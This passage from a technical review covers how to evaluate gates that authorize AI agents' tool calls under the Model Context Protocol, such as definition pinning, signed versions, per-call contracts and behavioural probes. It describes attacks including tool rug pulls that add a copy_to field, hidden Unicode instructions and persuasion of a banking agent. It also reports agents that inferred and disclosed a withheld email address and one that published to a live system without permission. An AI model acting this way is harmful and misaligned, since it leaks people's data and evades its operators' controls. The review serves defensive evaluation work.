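- the 48 matched pairs
- task outlines from public benchmarks, used for 24 of the pairs
- calls through the tool-calling code of two public benchmarks
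- a study of how the gate's costs grow with larger inputs

Keeping different kinds of evidence separate helps prevent overstated claims. Zhu and Wang don't count borrowing a task's outline from a public benchmark as running that benchmark. They count a call as runtime evidence only if outside software constructs and sends it, and they classify a handwritten sequence fed directly to the gate as replay. By that standard, 32 cases ran through outside software, with 258 calls, and every decision matched the reference result. All the calls went to the same simulated service, and no live model took part. The study therefore supports claims about decisions and about effects within that service, but not about whether an agent would still do useful work.

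Zhang and colleagues also used several kinds of evidence to test their session-history guard: labelled sequences of calls, replayed plans written by language models, and a case study with a real MCP file server. A replayed plan contains a model's choices, but it can't show how the model would respond if the guard blocked one.

### Deliberately broken gates and unseen scenarios

A perfect score may mean that the gate works or that the test is too easy. A tester can find out by breaking the gate on purpose and running the test again. For the invoice tool, the tester might make the gate check the definition only at the start of the session, or compare names instead of schemas. If the broken gate still passes, the test lacks a scenario that depends on the missing check. A gate that refuses every call should also fail the test.

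Millstone and colleagues' conformance tests caught all 20 faults they planted in individual stages of the gate and all three in the full pipeline that changed its behaviour on the test cases. Two other planted faults made no difference on those cases, so they may be harmless or may matter only in situations the cases don't cover. Zhu and Wang removed one safeguard at a time from their formal model and found a violation in each of the 13 weakened versions. The 2,692 rejected "mutants" they also report are altered records of what the gate did, so they are evidence about the program that checks those records, not about how well the scenarios expose a faulty gate.

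Broken gates reveal only the weaknesses that someone thought to plant. Held-out scenarios, which the gate's developers haven't seen, guard against overfitting the gate to its test set. Ideally, someone other than the developers writes them. Zhu and Wang wrote both their gate and their 48 pairs. Millstone and colleagues froze their tasks before the main run but don't claim that every component was new to the gate's developers.

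Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents without access to the original replications. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the agent, harm occurred in 11 of 30 sessions in the new versions and 11 of 33 in the originals. The overall rates are similar, but the two versions gave the same result on whether the harm recurred for only six of the 11 incidents. One author's version of a scenario is therefore weak evidence about that particular incident, even when the average across incidents is similar.

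Adaptive testing lets the attack respond to the defence. Wang and colleagues wrote attack variants for some of their replications using knowledge of the defence. Under checks at the tool layer, such as allowlists and spending caps, harm occurred in 26 of 730 ordinary sessions and 98 of 352 adaptive ones across the five models. The adaptive sessions cover only some of the replications, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a fixed set of attacks probably makes this kind of gate look safer than it is. Millstone and colleagues also used an adaptive attacker, a model that reworded its requests after each reply, but it had no information about the gate's policy, so this test was less demanding.

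### Scripted callers and live models

A scripted caller can make the same forbidden call in every trial, so a harmless result must come from the gate or the host, not the model's caution. In the Replit replication, the scripted reckless caller caused the harm, but GPT-5.6-luna caused none in 60 sessions. Even a gate that did nothing would have had a perfect record if it had been tested only with that model.

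Live models are needed to measure how often agents attempt forbidden actions and what they do after a refusal. An agent may finish the permitted part of the task, repeat the same call until it runs out of turns, or find a way around the refusal. In Millstone and colleagues' trials, four answers contained a protected email address that the gate had kept out of the model's context. The agents had worked it out from the person's name and the company's usual address format. Some of the answers included the address while explaining why the agent wouldn't disclose it.

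## What should be measured, and how certain are the figures?

To judge a gate, an operator needs to know how often it lets forbidden actions through, how much permitted work it stops, how soon it reacts to a change, how long it delays each call and which routes it doesn't monitor.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized execution rate | unauthorized actions that took effect ÷ unauthorized actions attempted |
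| False block rate | permitted actions that the gate blocked or held ÷ permitted actions attempted |
| Safe completion rate | tasks completed without any unauthorized effect ÷ tasks started |
| Change window, in time | time of the first correct decision − time of the change |
| Change window, in calls | number of calls wrongly admitted between those two times |
| Decision latency | time the gate returns its decision − time it receives the call |
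| Path coverage | routes to an effect on which the gate can stop it ÷ all routes to that effect |

Papers use other names for some of these measures. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for robots and reports its interception rate, the share of unauthorized actions it blocks, and its false rejection rate, the share of authorized actions it blocks. In 1,000 simulated trials, the gate blocked 490 of 507 unauthorized actions (96.6%) and none of 493 authorized ones. The paper gives the interception rate as 96.2%, an average over five random seeds. If every action the gate allowed took effect, the unauthorized execution rate is 3.4%.

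A gate that blocks every call has an unauthorized execution rate of zero, so that rate means little by itself. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared guards that run just before an agent writes to a database. One blocked the write if anything in the system had changed since the agent read its data, a second only if the record's version number had changed, and a third only if a fact the action depended on was no longer true. None allowed an unsafe write in 3,520 scripted trials on conditions the guards were built for. They safely completed 29.0%, 38.1% and 74.4% of the trials respectively.

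A test should count false blocks separately from the model's own mistakes, because otherwise an unreliable model would make the gate look too strict. *AgentGuardian* (2026) separates harmless runs that the gate stopped from those that failed because the model reasoned badly.

Evaluators need to count safe completions, where the agent finishes the user's task without causing harm, run by run. *AgentCap* (2026) reports task completion under attack and attack success as separate rates. If agents finished 60% of tasks and attacks succeeded in 20%, the share both finished and free of harm could be anything from 40% to 60%. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) avoids this problem by sorting runs into authorized completions, unauthorized commits, safe non-completions and infrastructure failures. In four runs, an agent published to a live system without permission and later published to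 a staging system with permission. The paper counts all four as unauthorized.

The change window should be measured in both time and tool calls. Suppose the invoice supplier adds `copy_to` at nine o'clock and the gate next reads the tool's definition at noon. The window is three hours, but the number of invoices sent out in that time could be zero or several hundred. Gupta's gate checks its approved interface files only at start-up, so an edited file went unnoticed until a restart. If a gate never catches a change, the tester should record the window as longer than the test, because dropping the case would mean the average covered only the changes that the gate caught.

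Latency figures depend on what the timer covers. The Open Agent Passport is a gate that checks each call against a signed list of the agent's permissions. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, reports a median decision time of 53 milliseconds, with 1% of decisions taking longer than about 75. These times exclude the network trip to the service. A local version took 174 milliseconds because it started a separate Python process. Qin and colleagues' gate averaged less than a microsecond, but it ran only as code inside a simulation. They expect messaging on a real robot to add 100 to 500 microseconds per service call. None of these figures includes waiting for a human reviewer, so calls held for review need a separate figure.

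Path coverage is the hardest to measure because someone must first list the routes. The support agent might reach the billing database through the framework's tool call, a script it runs, a scheduled job or a second agent. A gate in the framework hook alone would cover one of these four routes, or 25%, even if 99% of everyday calls went through that hook. The gate's own log can't be used to measure coverage, because calls that bypass the gate don't appear in it.

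### What the rate is divided by

The same events can produce different rates depending on whether attempts, sessions or tasks are counted. Suppose five tasks are each run four times, and in every session someone presses the agent to e-mail an invoice to an outsider. In 5 of the 20 sessions, the first attempt succeeds. In the other 15, the gate blocks the call, and the agent retries four more times without success. Only 5 of the 80 attempts succeed, which is 6%, but 25% of sessions end in a leak. If all five leaks come from two tasks, 40% of tasks leak at least once. Without the retries, the rate per attempt would be 25% instead of 6%, with the same five leaks.

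The rate of false blocks depends on whether it is measured per call or per task. If a gate wrongly blocks 2% of permitted calls, and the errors are independent, it will interrupt about 18% of tasks that need ten calls. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) counts whole traces, the sequences of actions that make up a run, so its false positive rate isn't comparable with a per-call rate.

Including both permitted and forbidden actions in the denominator also makes the rate of wrongful blocks depend on the mix of actions tested. The version-number guard in Zheng and colleagues' test blocked 80% of the harmless changes, but these blocks were only 36.4% of all decisions because many trials contained dangerous changes. In a separate experiment with randomly timed changes, the same guard's wrongful blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%. Dividing wrongful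 blocks by permitted actions alone removes most of this effect.

### Detected, blocked and prevented

A gate detects a problem if it raises any objection, and blocks a call if it refuses or holds it. It prevents an effect only if the effect then does not happen. Confirming this requires checking the outcome.

Gupta's 45 cases contain 35 unsafe requests and 10 safe ones. The full gate flagged all 35 unsafe requests, returning BLOCK for 29, REVIEW for three and WARN for three. A host lets a call proceed after a warning, so the gate blocked or held only 32. In a warning-only setting, it still flagged all 35 but blocked none. The number of effects prevented is unknown because the tested endpoint returned decisions without running any tools.

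Shadow mode lets every call through, so its false block count would be zero even if the gate had flagged all ten safe requests, and the blocks it records don't count as prevention. A REVIEW decision prevents the effect only until the reviewer answers.

Subtracting the detection rate from 100% does not give the prevention rate. When Qin and colleagues introduced violations during a robot's action, the gate detected 61.3% of them, and 22.2% continued unsafely. The remaining sixth or so were neither detected nor counted as continuing unsafely.

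### What a small sample can show

The true detection rate may be below 100% even when a test detects 35 of 35 problems. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion p from n cases is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 100% plus or minus zero here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that this formula also fails in other small evaluations. They generated results from known success rates, and with 100 cases the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods and also chooses the Wilson interval for yes-or-no outcomes.

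With z = 1.96, the limits of the 95% Wilson interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

When every case succeeds, the lower limit is n/(n + z²), which for 35 of 35 is 35/38.84, or about 90%. When no case has the outcome, the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), which for no false blocks in ten safe cases is 3.84/13.84, or about 28%. Gupta's result is therefore compatible with a gate that wrongly blocks a quarter of permitted calls. If only the 32 unsafe requests that the gate blocked or held count as successes, the rate is 32 of 35, or 91%, with an interval from 78% to 97%.

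Even these limits assume that the cases are independent draws from the calls the gate will face. Gupta wrote the cases to exercise the gate's checks, and he says the results don't give a false positive rate for production. The 35 unsafe cases also fall into 12 classes of two to four cases each. If the cases in a class pass or fail together, the evidence is closer to 12 successes in 12 independent cases, and the lower limit falls to 76%.

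*ToolGuardian* (2026) has the same problem. It reports that three versions of a policy checker each classified all 20 scenarios correctly, but acknowledges that the scenarios and rules were designed together. The score therefore shows that the software follows its specification.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) shows how much an author's choice of faults can hide a checker's failures. It describes a checker that tests whether tools keep to written contracts. A program introduced faults into a small artificial set of tools, without regard to the categories that the contracts covered. The checker missed 225 of the 229 faults that changed a tool's behaviour. No contract clause covered 119 of the missed faults. For another 86, a clause existed but the test inputs never triggered the fault, and the checker crashed on the remaining 20. A Wilson interval calculated only from faults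 that the contracts covered would not have revealed this miss rate.

### Repeated runs and paired comparisons

Repeated runs of a scenario provide less information than the same number of independent runs would. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) calls this the pseudo-replication trap. When four models each attempt three tasks, the twelve results aren't independent, because runs of the same task share its structure. If all twelve runs succeed, the lower limit on the success rate is 76% if every run is treated as independent, but 44% if only the three tasks are.

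*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) measured how similar repeated runs can be. A coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times, in two sessions of 512 runs each. It never solved 83 of the tasks and solved 10 every time, so only 35 had mixed results.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

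(τ² + w/N) ÷ M

Here τ² is the variance in the true success rate between tasks, and w is the average variance between runs of the same task. Adding tasks reduces both terms, while adding runs per task reduces only w/N.

In the coding test, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) of one session's success rate was about 1.0 percentage point for performance on the same 128 tasks. Treating all 512 runs as independent gives 1.75 points. Milletarì and Kundu's formula, applied to the test's published figures, gives about 3.0 points for performance on new tasks of the same kind. Unlimited further runs of the same tasks would lower this only to 2.8 points, whereas doubling the number of tasks would lower it to 2.1. The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample, and more runs cannot correct for an unrepresentative set.

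A tester comparing two gates can remove some of this noise by giving both the same scenarios. *AgentCap* uses identical tasks, attacks and model settings with and without its gate. Zheng and colleagues recorded 3,456 actions proposed by models and replayed each one under every guard, so differences between guards can't come from changes in what the model proposed. They calculated their intervals by resampling whole task templates, because the proposals came from only 16 of them.

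The analysis has to pair the two gates' results on each action. Suppose an old gate lets 60 of 400 unauthorized actions through and a new one lets 48 through, an improvement of three percentage points. Let b be the number that only the new gate stops and c the number that only the old gate stops. The standard error of the improvement is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, where n is the number of actions. If the new gate stops everything the old one did and 12 more actions (b = 12, c = 0), the 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 4.7 points. If it stops 36 that the old gate missed but misses 24 that the old gate stopped (b = 36, c = 24), the interval runs from −0.8 to 6.8 points, and the new gate may be no better. The totals are the same in both cases, so a report should include b and c as well.

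### The Open Agent Passport testbed

Uchibeke's test of the Open Agent Passport is far larger than Gupta's and uses human attackers. His company, which develops the gate, ran a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. He compares two of the contest's five tiers.

| | Permissive tier | Restrictive tier |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Any merchant, high limits | No capabilities, $0 limit |
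| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Gate decisions | 586 | 1,911 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |
| 95% Wilson interval | 71.5% to 77.5% | 0% to 0.44% |

The upper limit of 0.44% assumes that the 879 attempts were independent, which they almost certainly weren't. The two tiers had 1,667 attempts in total, but the whole contest had only 1,151 sessions, so some sessions must have included more than one attempt. If the 879 attempts had come from 100 people, and each person counted once, the upper limit would be 3.7%.

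The policy matters more than the sample size in interpreting this result. An agent with no capabilities isn't allowed to make any transfer, so the gate's algorithm refuses legitimate and fraudulent payments alike. Elsewhere in the paper, Uchibeke describes the restrictive tier as allowing transfers to approved recipients within the limits, but a limit of $0 rules out any transfer. He reports no legitimate payments in that tier, so its false block rate is unknown. In the test, 879 attempts at persuasion failed to get a transfer past the gate, which is useful evidence about enforcement but doesn't show that the gate can distinguish legitimate transfers from fraudulent ones.

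The 74.6% comes from the permissive tier, where the same gate was running but allowed 581 of 586 calls because the policy permitted them, so it isn't the failure rate of an agent without a gate. Attackers succeeded in 99% of the attempts that produced a gate decision. The other 202 attempts produced none. Uchibeke attributes all 202 to the model declining to make the transfer, but they probably include seven successful attempts made before the gate was fully connected.

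Uchibeke calls the attackers in the two tiers comparable but acknowledges that participants chose their own tier. The median conversation was two turns in both tiers, but the restrictive tier, which had a $5,000 prize, attracted more of the persistent attackers. This difference hardly affects the restrictive tier's count of zero successful attacks, since any group would fail against a policy that denies everything. The comparison measures the effect of changing the policy from permissive to closed. Uchibeke describes no change to the transfer tool after its approval, so the contest provides no evidence about tool changes.

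### How many alarms are right

A gate with good detection and few false blocks can still raise mostly false alarms if dangerous changes are rare. Suppose a gate runs 1,000 checks, and in 120 of them the tool has changed in a way that needs new approval. If the gate detects 90% of these changes and wrongly blocks 5% of the unchanged tools, it raises 108 true alarms and 44 false ones (5% of 880), so 71% of its alarms are right. That share would fall if such changes were rarer and the gate's detection and false-block rates stayed the same.

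If only 10 of the 1,000 checks involve a changed tool, the same gate raises 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones, and only 15% are right. To get back to 71%, it would have to reduce its false block rate from 5% to about 0.4%. In general, if a share c of checks involve a changed tool, the gate detects a share d of those and wrongly blocks a share f of the rest, the proportion of alarms that are right is

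dc ÷ (dc + f(1 − c))

The lower share is probably closer to what a gate would record if it checked every call. The changes that *ProbeID* found took place over eleven weeks, and an agent may call a tool hundreds of times between changes. Once the operator has approved or rejected a new version, later checks of that version don't count as new changes.

A small test makes these figures uncertain. Zero false blocks in ten safe cases is compatible with a false block rate of up to 28%. At that rate, even with 120 changed tools in 1,000 checks, the gate would raise about 244 false alarms and 108 true ones, so only 31% of its alarms would be correct.

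## Which changes does checking a tool's declared interface catch?

A gate that checks a tool's declared interface catches only changes to the parts of the interface it compares. The comparison can work in three ways: the client stores a fingerprint of the approved definition, the supplier signs each version, or the operator writes a contract that the gate applies to every call.

### Pinning the definition

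When the operator approves the invoice tool, a client that pins definitions writes the definition in a fixed form, computes its hash and stores the hash with the approval. The client computes the hash again each time it fetches the tool list. If the two hashes differ, the client hides the tool from the model, refuses calls to it and shows the operator the old and new definitions. Once the operator approves the new definition, the client replaces the old hash with the new one.

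The fixed form matters because even a change in spacing changes the hash. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, describes a recheck of records from a scanner that stripped whitespace before hashing. The recheck hashed the raw text and wrongly marked 34 of 781 records as out of date.

Pinning the whole definition would suspend the invoice tool for `copy_to`, but also for the harmless `language` field. It would miss the leaking backend and the withdrawn permission, because neither changes the definition.

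Pinning only part of a tool's definition misses changes to the rest. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner for rug pulls, among other attacks, but the version that Ameur and colleagues tested hashed only descriptions, so it gave no warning when their server widened a tool's schema without changing its description. The rule in the Cursor replication, which cut harmful sessions from 15 of 16 to none, had the same gap.

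Checking a tool's definition also misses changes to the server's address, which isn't part of the definition. *Same Name, Different Server* found that 370 servers, 4.2% of those with more than one registered version, had kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. A client would have to pin the address too to catch these moves, although many of them are probably routine.

MCP does not require any of these checks. A server can notify clients that its tools have changed, but the notification only prompts a client to refresh its list (Rashidi, 2026, *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*). Rashidi tried eight ways of delivering hostile text through a server and reports that the protocol did not require a new approval in any of them. Only one of the eight changed a definition after approval, so the other seven are weak evidence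 on this point. A proposal for servers to publish a hash of every tool was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record from a separate MCP project.

### Signed versions and permissions

*ETDI*, short for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, adds the supplier's signature to pinning. The supplier signs the whole definition, including its version number and the permissions the tool needs. A client then follows these steps:

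1. Verify the signature with the supplier's public key, and reject the tool if it fails.
2. Look up the last approved version. If the tool is new or its version number is higher, ask for approval.
3. If the version number is the same but the content hash differs, record possible tampering and ask for approval.
4. If the version number is lower, log a warning and apply the client's policy on old versions.
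5. Store the accepted version, its hash and its permissions.

The signature lets the client reject some changes without asking anyone. An attacker who takes over the invoice supplier's server but not its signing key can't produce a validly signed definition containing `copy_to`. With pinning alone, the operator would see the new definition and might approve it. If the supplier itself turns malicious, the signature is valid, and the client has to catch the change by comparing the definition with the approved version, as in ordinary pinning.

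The list of permissions helps less with `copy_to`. If the supplier sends the e-mail from its own server, the tool needs no new access to the operator's systems, so its declared permissions can still cover only reading invoices. To catch the change, the operator would have to notice the new field.

At step 4, the published pseudocode marks the place for a policy but doesn't include one, so as written it accepts the older version and stores it as approved. With GitHub's MCP server, a client could then fall back from version 1.4 to version 1.3, which creates public repositories by default.

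A signed definition can also include a hash of the backend's API specification, a machine-readable description of the operations the backend offers. A change to that specification then requires a new version, even if the tool's description and schema stay the same. But the supplier writes the specification, and the backend can start copying invoices elsewhere without any change to it. The hash would also miss the paper's example of a rug pull, in which a wallpaper tool keeps the label "v1.0" while new code on its server searches the user's documents for financial data. If the supplier republishes the old signed definition, every step above succeeds.

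*ETDI* includes working code but reports no measurements of attacks stopped or approvals requested. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in March 2026 and revised that August, also proposes signed tool definitions.

### A contract checked at each call

Gupta's ToolContractGate compares each request with a contract the operator has written for the tool. For the invoice tool, the contract would specify the tool's name, its allowed versions, the permission to read invoices, a read-only side-effect level and the input schema. The table lists the gate's ten checks in order. The last column matches each of the benchmark's 12 classes of unsafe request to a check, based on the class's name.

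| Check | When the gate objects | Default decision | Unsafe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | No contract has the requested ID | BLOCK | 0 |
| Version | The contract doesn't allow the requested version | BLOCK | 3 |
| Tool binding | The requested tool isn't the one in the contract | BLOCK | 6 |
| Scope | The request lacks a required permission | BLOCK | 4 |
| Input schema | The arguments don't fit the stored schema | BLOCK | 8 |
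| Provenance | The approved API file failed its start-up hash check | BLOCK | 0 |
| Side effect | The request declares a stronger effect than the contract permits | BLOCK | 3 |
| Confirmation | The contract requires confirmation and the request reports none | BLOCK | 5 |
| Payload limit | The arguments exceed the size limit | WARN | 3 |
| Audit class | The request declares a lower sensitivity than the contract | REVIEW | 3 |

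If no contract matches, the gate stops and returns BLOCK. Otherwise it runs the remaining checks and returns the most severe decision, ranked from most to least severe as BLOCK, REVIEW, WARN and ALLOW. An oversized request that also lacks a permission therefore gets BLOCK, and the response lists both violations.

The gate doesn't fetch the supplier's current definition, so it responds to `copy_to` only when the model uses the field. If the stored schema rejects undeclared fields, the gate blocks the call; if the schema allows them, the address passes through. The stricter schema would also block calls that include `language`, but that field is optional, so lookups that omit it would continue without a new approval. None of the checks reads the tool's description. The scope check would catch the withdrawn billing permission if the host sends the agent's current permissions with the request.

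The provenance check detects damage to the operator's own records. Each contract can name an approved API specification and store its SHA-256 hash. When the gate starts, it hashes its local copy of that file and records whether the result matches the stored hash. If the hashes don't match or the file is missing, the gate returns BLOCK for later calls under that contract. The check doesn't detect changes to the supplier's live service, because those leave the local file unchanged.

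An edit made after start-up goes undetected until the next restart. Hashing the file again on every call or on a schedule would shorten that delay, though Gupta hasn't measured the overhead. The gate would still be checking the local copy. An attacker who can edit both the file and the stored hash can defeat the check.

### The 45-case test

Gupta wrote 45 requests against 12 contracts for invented business services, such as a product catalogue and a ticket system. He ran each request in every combination of four modes and five settings, which gives 900 evaluations of the same 45 cases.

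| Configuration | Unsafe requests flagged, of 35 | Blocked or held |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 0 |
| Schema check alone | 8 | 8 |
| Full gate | 35 | 32 |
| Full gate without the version check | 32 | 29 |
| Full gate without the schema check | 27 | 24 |
| Full gate without the provenance check | 35 | 32 |
| Full gate, warnings only | 35 | 0 |

The full gate blocked 29 unsafe requests, held three and only warned about three oversized ones. No configuration blocked or held any of the ten safe requests.

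The gate missed exactly the three version cases when the version check was removed, and exactly the eight schema cases when the schema check was removed. No other check caught them, as one would expect if each case was written to break a single rule. Removing the provenance check changed no results because no case has a failed hash. Gupta tested the hash comparison in separate unit tests. None of the 12 classes covers an unknown contract, and he didn't measure the gate without its scope, side-effect or confirmation checks.

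The cases vary the request rather than a running tool. In those labelled "wrong operation binding", for example, the request names a different tool, whereas the harder problem is a different backend responding under the same name. The safe cases are also easier than the harmless updates an operator would see. Five are ordinary requests, and the others are variants with changes such as extra permissions, voluntary confirmation or a stricter audit class. None adds an optional field to a tool, so the absence of false blocks doesn't show how the gate would handle the `language` update.

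Many of the detections depend on information that the experimenter supplied. A request has to declare its own side effects, confirmation and audit class, and the gate skips the comparison for any that are missing. Eleven of the 35 unsafe cases fall under those three checks. A `tools/call` message contains only a name and arguments, so the host would have to get the rest from a trusted source. Servers are a poor source because a malicious one can give false information and others may leave it out. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that the omission rate for safety annotations was 17.3 percentage points higher among randomly chosen servers than in a curated set.

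The test endpoint ran no tools, so the results cover authorization decisions but not the effects of running the tools. If the invoice backend began writing to the database while every request still declared the tool read-only, the full gate would allow the calls. Gupta lists this kind of change as one the gate can't detect.

He also reports three faults in the archived results and scripts:

- The field that marks each decision as correct ignores the chosen settings when only the schema check runs. With that check switched off or reduced to warnings, it marks eight expected results as wrong and shows 37 of 45 correct.
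- The totals printed by the test program leave the five safe variants out of the false-block denominator.
- The convenience script runs only the full setting, so it produces 180 evaluations instead of 900.

None of this changes the counts in the table, which come from the recorded decisions. Gupta reran the whole set with the right command and got the same decisions in all 900 records. That shows that the program is deterministic, but not that the cases are representative. The timings are less reliable, since they all come from a single run without a controlled warm-up. The schema check alone averaged 0.69 milliseconds, while the full gate, which does more work, averaged 0.18.

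### Admitting a server

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a check on the server, whereas the mechanisms so far concern individual tools. It was developed for an agent gateway called Enclawed. The server publishes a small signed document that states its identity, its publisher and the sensitivity of data it may handle. Before the first call, the host confirms that the signature comes from a trusted, unexpired key that is authorized to sign for that sensitivity level. The host also checks that the level is high enough for the task and, if the document lists permitted addresses, that the server's address is among them.

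Admitting a server doesn't authorize all its tools. The operator keeps a separate list of tool names for each server, and the host refuses calls to any other tool before sending anything. If the invoice supplier added a `delete_invoice` tool, the agent couldn't call it. But the `copy_to` parameter would pass, because `invoice_lookup` is already on the list and neither the list nor the signed document contains a schema.

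Metere leaves such changes to a separate monitor, which would compare each tool's current definition with a stored baseline. This keeps the signed document small, because it doesn't have to hold baselines and change histories, and the host doesn't have to repeat the full identity check on every message. The monitor still depends on admission, because without a verified identity an impostor could supply the baseline. The monitor takes its baseline when it first sees the tool after admission. If the tool changed between the operator's review and that moment, the changed version becomes the baseline, so storing the definition that the operator approved would be safer.

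The signature also doesn't prove that the original supplier still controls the server. The signed document has no expiry date of its own (Metere lists adding one as future work), so someone who bought the supplier's expired domain could serve a saved copy from the same address. The copy would pass the checks for as long as the host trusted the signing key. Few servers can use the scheme yet. Google publishes no such document for its Gmail server, one of the servers that prompted the design, so the host relies on a locally signed configuration and the list of tool names.

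Metere reports that the gate refused all 27,025 distinct unlisted tool names and 14,378 forged documents that a language model generated. The number of attempts adds little evidence, because the gate accepts only exact names and the model had no signing key. None of the reported tests changed a tool after admission.

### What strict pinning costs

The best figures on the burden of pinning come from Ameur and colleagues, who compared successive releases of 39 MCP server packages published between January 2025 and September 2026. They counted how often different rules would require a new approval of an existing tool. The last column uses their own definition of a widening change, in which the new schema accepts a value that the old one did not and calls written for the old schema still work.

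| Rule | Approvals requested | Widening changes accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| Pin the input schema only | 1,197 | 0 |
| SchemaCaps, with no fields marked harmless | 645 | 0 |
| Ask only when old calls might fail | 617 | 412 |

Full pinning triggered 2,004 requests, 807 of which concerned only a description or title. Pinning the schema alone avoids those 807 but still triggers requests for changes that restrict a tool. The rule that protects old calls triggers requests about as often as SchemaCaps, but roughly half of its requests concern such restrictions, and it accepts every widening change without a request.

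A widening change doesn't always give a tool more power. Among the 412, the researchers found at least 76 by hand that added or widened an argument with real authority, such as a destination address or a choice of command shell. That is about 4% of the approvals requested under full pinning, or 6% of those under schema pinning. The true share may be higher, because they judged only some of the affected arguments, and only in changes that left old calls working. But an operator who sees about 25 other requests for each one known to involve real authority may stop reading them. The study had no users, so it did not measure this, but Ameur and colleagues warn that even 645 questions encourage people to approve automatically.

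Full pinning would have required far more approvals for some servers than for others. Official servers would have needed 109 approvals across 337 updates, about one for every three updates. Popular third-party servers would have needed 1,895 across 228 updates, more than eight per update. Bharti found a similar concentration in the MCP registry, where three-quarters of regularly observed entries never changed in 89 days and the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes. Those entries contain a short description of each server, not its tool definitions, so they support the uneven pattern but don't show how many approvals pinning would require.

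Some of the burden also comes from counting each tool separately. One server added the same two file-path arguments to 37 tools, which a client could present as a single question. Because the packages in the study run on the operator's machine, an operator can stay on an approved release and review changes only when upgrading, though this delays security fixes. An operator can't do that with the invoice tool, since the supplier decides which version runs.

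Full pinning has an advantage over the rules that trigger fewer questions because it also responds when hostile instructions are added to a tool's description, a change SchemaCaps ignores. The extra questions are probably worth it for a tool that can move money or send data out. A schema rule may be enough for a public weather lookup, as long as the agent doesn't also have more powerful tools that a hostile description could lead it to misuse.

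That advantage depends on the operator being able to see what changed. One of Rashidi's eight techniques hides instructions in Unicode characters that ordinary displays don't show but the model still receives. If the supplier added such text to the description, the hash would change and the client would ask for approval, but the old and new descriptions would look identical to the operator. A supplier's signature wouldn't help, because it would cover the hidden characters too. Rashidi proposes that the approval screen represent every character the model will receive.

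## Can a gate detect changed behaviour behind an unchanged interface?

A gate can detect some of these changes, but only if they affect something it observes. Checking definition hashes and request contracts won't reveal that the invoice supplier has replaced the code behind `invoice_lookup`. A gate could instead send test calls to the tool and compare the answers with earlier ones, or monitor the answers to the agent's own calls. If the operator runs the server, the gate can also monitor which files and network addresses the tool uses.

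### Repeating calls the tool has already answered

*ProbeID* describes a gate that relies on test calls, or probes. The first three steps happen when the operator approves the tool, and the others whenever the gate checks it:

1. Generate valid inputs from the tool's schema, such as boundary values and different combinations of optional fields.
2. Call the tool with each input and store the answers as a trusted reference.
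3. Remove fields that normally vary between calls, such as timestamps and request numbers, and sort the remaining fields so that their order doesn't matter.
4. Draw a secret random sample of the stored inputs, send them to the server that now answers under the tool's name, and clean its answers in the same way.
5. Measure the distance between each new answer and the stored one, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and take the average.
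6. Accept the tool if the average is small enough, and otherwise abstain. When the gate abstains, the host can refuse the call or ask a person.

If an answer consists of named fields, the distance is the share of fields that differ, and a nested field that partly matches counts as a partial difference. Step 3 can hide real changes because the twelve field names it removes include `id` and `date`. An invoice tool could therefore return the wrong date on every invoice without increasing the distance.

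The sampled probes have to be secret because a server that knows them can answer them correctly and change its answers to all other inputs. Suppose a server keeps the original answers for a share ρ of the possible inputs, and chooses those inputs before the gate draws m probes. The chance that every probe misses the changed part is ρᵐ, which is about 19% for ρ = 0.9 and 16 probes. In a live test at these settings, with the original tool also available, the gate identified the original in 84% of 160 trials and abstained in the rest. When the server knew the probes in advance, the gate abstained every time.

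### How many probes does the gate need?

The main theorem in *ProbeID* covers a search that returns several tools with the same description, where the gate picks the one whose answers are closest to the reference. It picks a tool that behaves like the original with probability at least 1 − δ if

m > (2/γ²) ln(2(n + k)/δ)

Here m is the number of probes sent to each candidate, n is the number of tools excluding impostors, k is the number of impostors, and ln is the natural logarithm. The tester sets δ, the acceptable probability of a wrong choice. The margin γ is the smallest amount by which any impostor's expected distance from the reference exceeds the original's.

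The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average of m independent random values between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by at least ε. The bound is 2exp(−2mε²). The original stays closest if this difference is below γ/2 for every candidate. Adding the bounds for all n + k candidates shows that the probability that at least one difference is γ/2 or more is at most 2(n + k)exp(−mγ²/2). Setting this below δ gives the formula.

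With γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the number of probes per candidate rises only from 48 for nine candidates to 66 for 90, although the total rises from 432 calls to 5,940. Reducing the margin γ to 0.1 has a much larger effect, raising the number for nine candidates from 48 probes each to 1,178.

The theorem assumes that the original is among the candidates, that the gate draws its probes at random, and that one probe doesn't affect the answer to the next. It also assumes that every impostor differs from the original by at least γ on the inputs the gate draws from. An operator can't know γ in advance, because it depends on what the impostor changed. The formula is for a gate that must choose a tool. A gate that can abstain needs about four times as many probes to guarantee an answer (189 instead of 48 in the first example).

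### When only one server answers

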